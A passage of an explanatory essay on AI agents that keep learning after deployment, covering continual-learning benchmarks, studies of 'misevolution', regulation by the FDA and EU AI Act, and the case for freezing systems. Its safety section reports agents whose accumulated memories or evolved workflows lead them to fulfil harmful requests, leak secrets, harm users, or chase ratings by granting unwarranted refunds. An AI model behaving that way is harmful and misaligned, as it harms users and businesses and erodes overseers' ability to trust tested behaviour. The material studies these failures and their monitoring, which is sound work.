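| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it with the same model and at the same cost. The task series are also only tens of problems long, whereas an assistant that works for months would outgrow its context window and need to select or compress what it keeps. The benchmark has not yet tested methods that change the model's weights.

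A system can have a high gain without performing well. The notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a respectable gain of 18.2%, but it earned far less reward than the same model with full context. Asawa and colleagues therefore report both gain and reward.

They also divide the gain by when it occurs. Gain on the first problem after conditions change comes from knowledge that carried over, while gain on later problems can come from learning the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with full context had almost no gain on those first problems, so it seems to have learned each phase nearly from scratch.

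Other recent benchmarks use similar comparisons. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents do five series of 100 subtasks twice, once in sequence with a growing library of skills and once treating each subtask independently. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) plots the learning curves of eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) uses small machine learning research projects as tasks and measures how earlier projects change where an agent starts, what it explores and what it achieves.

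*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is more ambitious, but its main score is harder to interpret. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments from one job. In one task, an engineer assesses an upgrade to a chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fix, gets security approval and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures. The model's weights stay frozen, but its notes and skills carry over.

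The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, with two tries at each assignment. The paper presents this as evidence that sustained learning from experience is difficult for current models. But consider an agent that never learns and passes each assignment it reaches with probability 0.75. On average, it would pass

(0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵)/5 = 46%

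of the assignments and complete 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tasks. The two headline figures are therefore about what we would expect from a capable agent that learned nothing. They don't prove that it learned nothing, because the assignments get harder and a steady pass rate could conceal some learning. Running the same system with its notes erased after each assignment would help to separate the two.

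*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) measures decline instead of improvement. It describes an assistant that retrieves the wrong client's budget after similar entries build up in its memory, and an agent that works reliably for weeks and then gets worse without warning after its memory is condensed.

### When adaptation weakens safety

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended and possibly harmful behaviour. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows).

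In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. In the workflow experiment, an automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for a better sequence of steps for ordinary coding tasks. The researchers also tried a simple remedy in each case, telling the first agent to treat its memories as reference material only and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

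| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The agent's weights stayed the same throughout the memory experiment, so a safety test of the model alone would have missed the change. The comparison does not show whether these particular strategies caused the change or whether any long passage of coding advice would have had the same effect. The new workflow looked harmless because it only generated three solutions and combined them, but it tended to favour the most detailed solution, which is often the most harmful one when the request is harmful.

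Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated also became less safe. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Across eight models, agents handled a risky second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because a tool they had made earlier was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. Each agent did only two tasks, so this figure doesn't measure whether agents become less careful over time.

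A simulation of customer service shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. Shao and colleagues ran an agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning of this change. This was only one simulated run, so it doesn't establish how often such collapses happen.

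In a related experiment, the researchers wrote the agents' memories of past experiences themselves, for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading 2025 models given these memories chose actions that had succeeded before but harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, no model did so. The experiment shows how strongly a misleading memory can influence an agent, but it didn't measure how often agents form such memories.

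In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that accumulate ordinary memories with no attacker involved. They first showed why watching an agent over time isn't enough. An email agent worked through 1,867 messages, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company. Its privacy and safety violations increased, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the messages became more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

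Their solution is a version of testing the update rule:

1. Replay the first part of a history to build up the agent's memory.
2. Put a fixed set of 40 requests to that snapshot, without letting it save anything.
3. Put the same requests to the same model without memory.
4. Attribute a violation to memory only if the agent with memory responds unsafely, the model without memory responds safely, and the unsafe content can be traced to a stored item.
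5. Repeat with 200 more interactions in memory.

Researchers tested eight memory designs on simulated records from a medical practice and a university registrar, with about 4,000 interactions each. Designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%, which generally rose as memory grew. A design that used only recent items stayed mostly between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the interactions left most of the increase in place, which suggests that the amount stored matters more than the order.

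In one failure from the Enron mailbox, two legitimate messages said that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The memory system summarized them as a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither message.

The high rates come from requests chosen to be difficult, each of which had caused a violation in at least one design during a pilot run. Rates on a random set of requests were lower but showed the same upward trend. Al-Tawaha and colleagues warn against treating either set of rates as the rate in real use.

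They also tested agents that work directly in a user's files and command line. Each had followed its own saved notes for 20 workflows that could expose a password or similar secret. As the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine work to the memory, exposures increased in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's final rates on the two platforms, 10% and 30%, are only two and six workflows. The increase might be due to the routine content, as the researchers suggest, or just to the longer context.

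These effects were all measured in experiments. The claim that months of ordinary use will make deployed agents less safe is still a forecast, because none of the experiments measured failures among real users. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) says that research on memory likewise does not establish how common the failures are in deployed systems. It still recommends that agents store as little as possible by default, in a form that people can review and revoke. This seems sensible, since limiting what agents store would do less harm than waiting to find out how often they fail.

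A retrieval monitor is another partial remedy. The agent has to retrieve a harmful item from memory before misusing it, so a program can check the retrieved items before the agent answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that caught 97% to 98% of the violations, but judging from its reported scores, roughly half of its alarms were false.

### What regulators allow to change

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change usually requires a new submission. This approach doesn't work well for software that learns, so a December 2022 law lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance.

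The FDA's current recommendations are in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to August 18, 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorized it.

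Suppose a company sells software that identifies suspicious skin lesions. Its plan might allow retraining on new images every three months, provided that each new version detects at least 92% of cancers in an independent set of test images. If a version detects 93% and meets the plan's other conditions, the company can release it without asking the agency again. Releasing a version that detects only 90% would deviate from the plan, which could make the sale illegal. In terms of the two equations, the agency has authorized limits on g and a test for each new state.

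The previous version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) applies both to changes people make and to "continuous learning", in which software makes them automatically. Manufacturers bring many new devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. The guidance explains that if the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes. Otherwise, small changes could gradually lower the standard for the next device.

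Approval in advance leaves open how to monitor a device in use. By June 2026 the FDA had authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI. The Congressional Research Service reports a continuing debate over whether the FDA needs new powers to check how these devices perform after release.

European law takes a similar approach. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the word "may" means that the definition also covers systems that don't change after deployment. The Act has two rules specifically for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use.

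Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A bank's lending software could create one by rejecting everyone from one district. The bank would then never see that some of them would have repaid, and retraining the software on its own records would preserve the mistake. The refund agent was also in a feedback loop, since its refunds produced the ratings that trained it to give more.

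Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, whenever the system is substantially modified. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The Act also requires monitoring after release, partly because some systems continue to learn (recital 155).

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of July 8, 2026, has since amended the Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), also in the National Law Review, it took effect on July 27 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. These two rules therefore do not yet bind anyone.

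Both the American and the European approach suit changes that arrive in batches, such as a retrained model every three months. They are harder to apply to an assistant that writes itself a note after every task. Its provider can describe in advance what types of notes it may keep, but the most important change may be a single sentence about refunds in one of those notes.

### The case for freezing

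Freezing a system avoids most of these problems. If a customer complains about an answer, engineers can send the same request to the same version and reproduce the failure, as long as they also control any random choices. They can find out which version gave the answer and who approved it. If a new version is worse, they can restore the old one and know from its record how it performs.

Reproducing an answer and restoring an earlier state are both harder when a system keeps learning. To reproduce an answer, engineers need the exact state that produced it, so they have to save that state or replay the history. Restoring an earlier state can erase useful learning. Suppose an assistant picks up a harmful habit at interaction 3,000 and somebody notices at interaction 4,000. Going back to the state before the habit removes it, along with everything useful the assistant has learned since. Deleting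 only the harmful note would be better, but this works only if the habit is in a single note that somebody can find. A habit learned in a network's weights generally isn't stored in one identifiable place.

Freezing has to cover the memory as well as the weights, as the agent that wrote down its own coding strategies demonstrates.

Test results can stop applying even to a frozen system, because the bound also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Suppose the office assistant never fails on ordinary requests but fails on 5% of those that involve a new tax form. If that form appears in 1% of the test requests, the overall failure rate is 0.05%, and the assistant has a 61% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. If the form later appears in 20% of requests, the unchanged assistant's failure rate rises to 1%, more than three times the bound.

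The heating and semiconductor studies described earlier found the same weakness in real data, so a frozen system still needs monitoring. The advantage of freezing is that when performance drops, engineers can rule out a change in the system and look for one in its surroundings.

Retraining on a schedule keeps much of this advantage, because engineers can test each version before release, keep the old one in reserve and compare the two on current requests. A spam filter, though, may need updates too often for a full test of each one. Its developers can still set a limit that learning can't change, such as always sending suspicious messages to a folder the user can check, so that a bad update can't delete anything.
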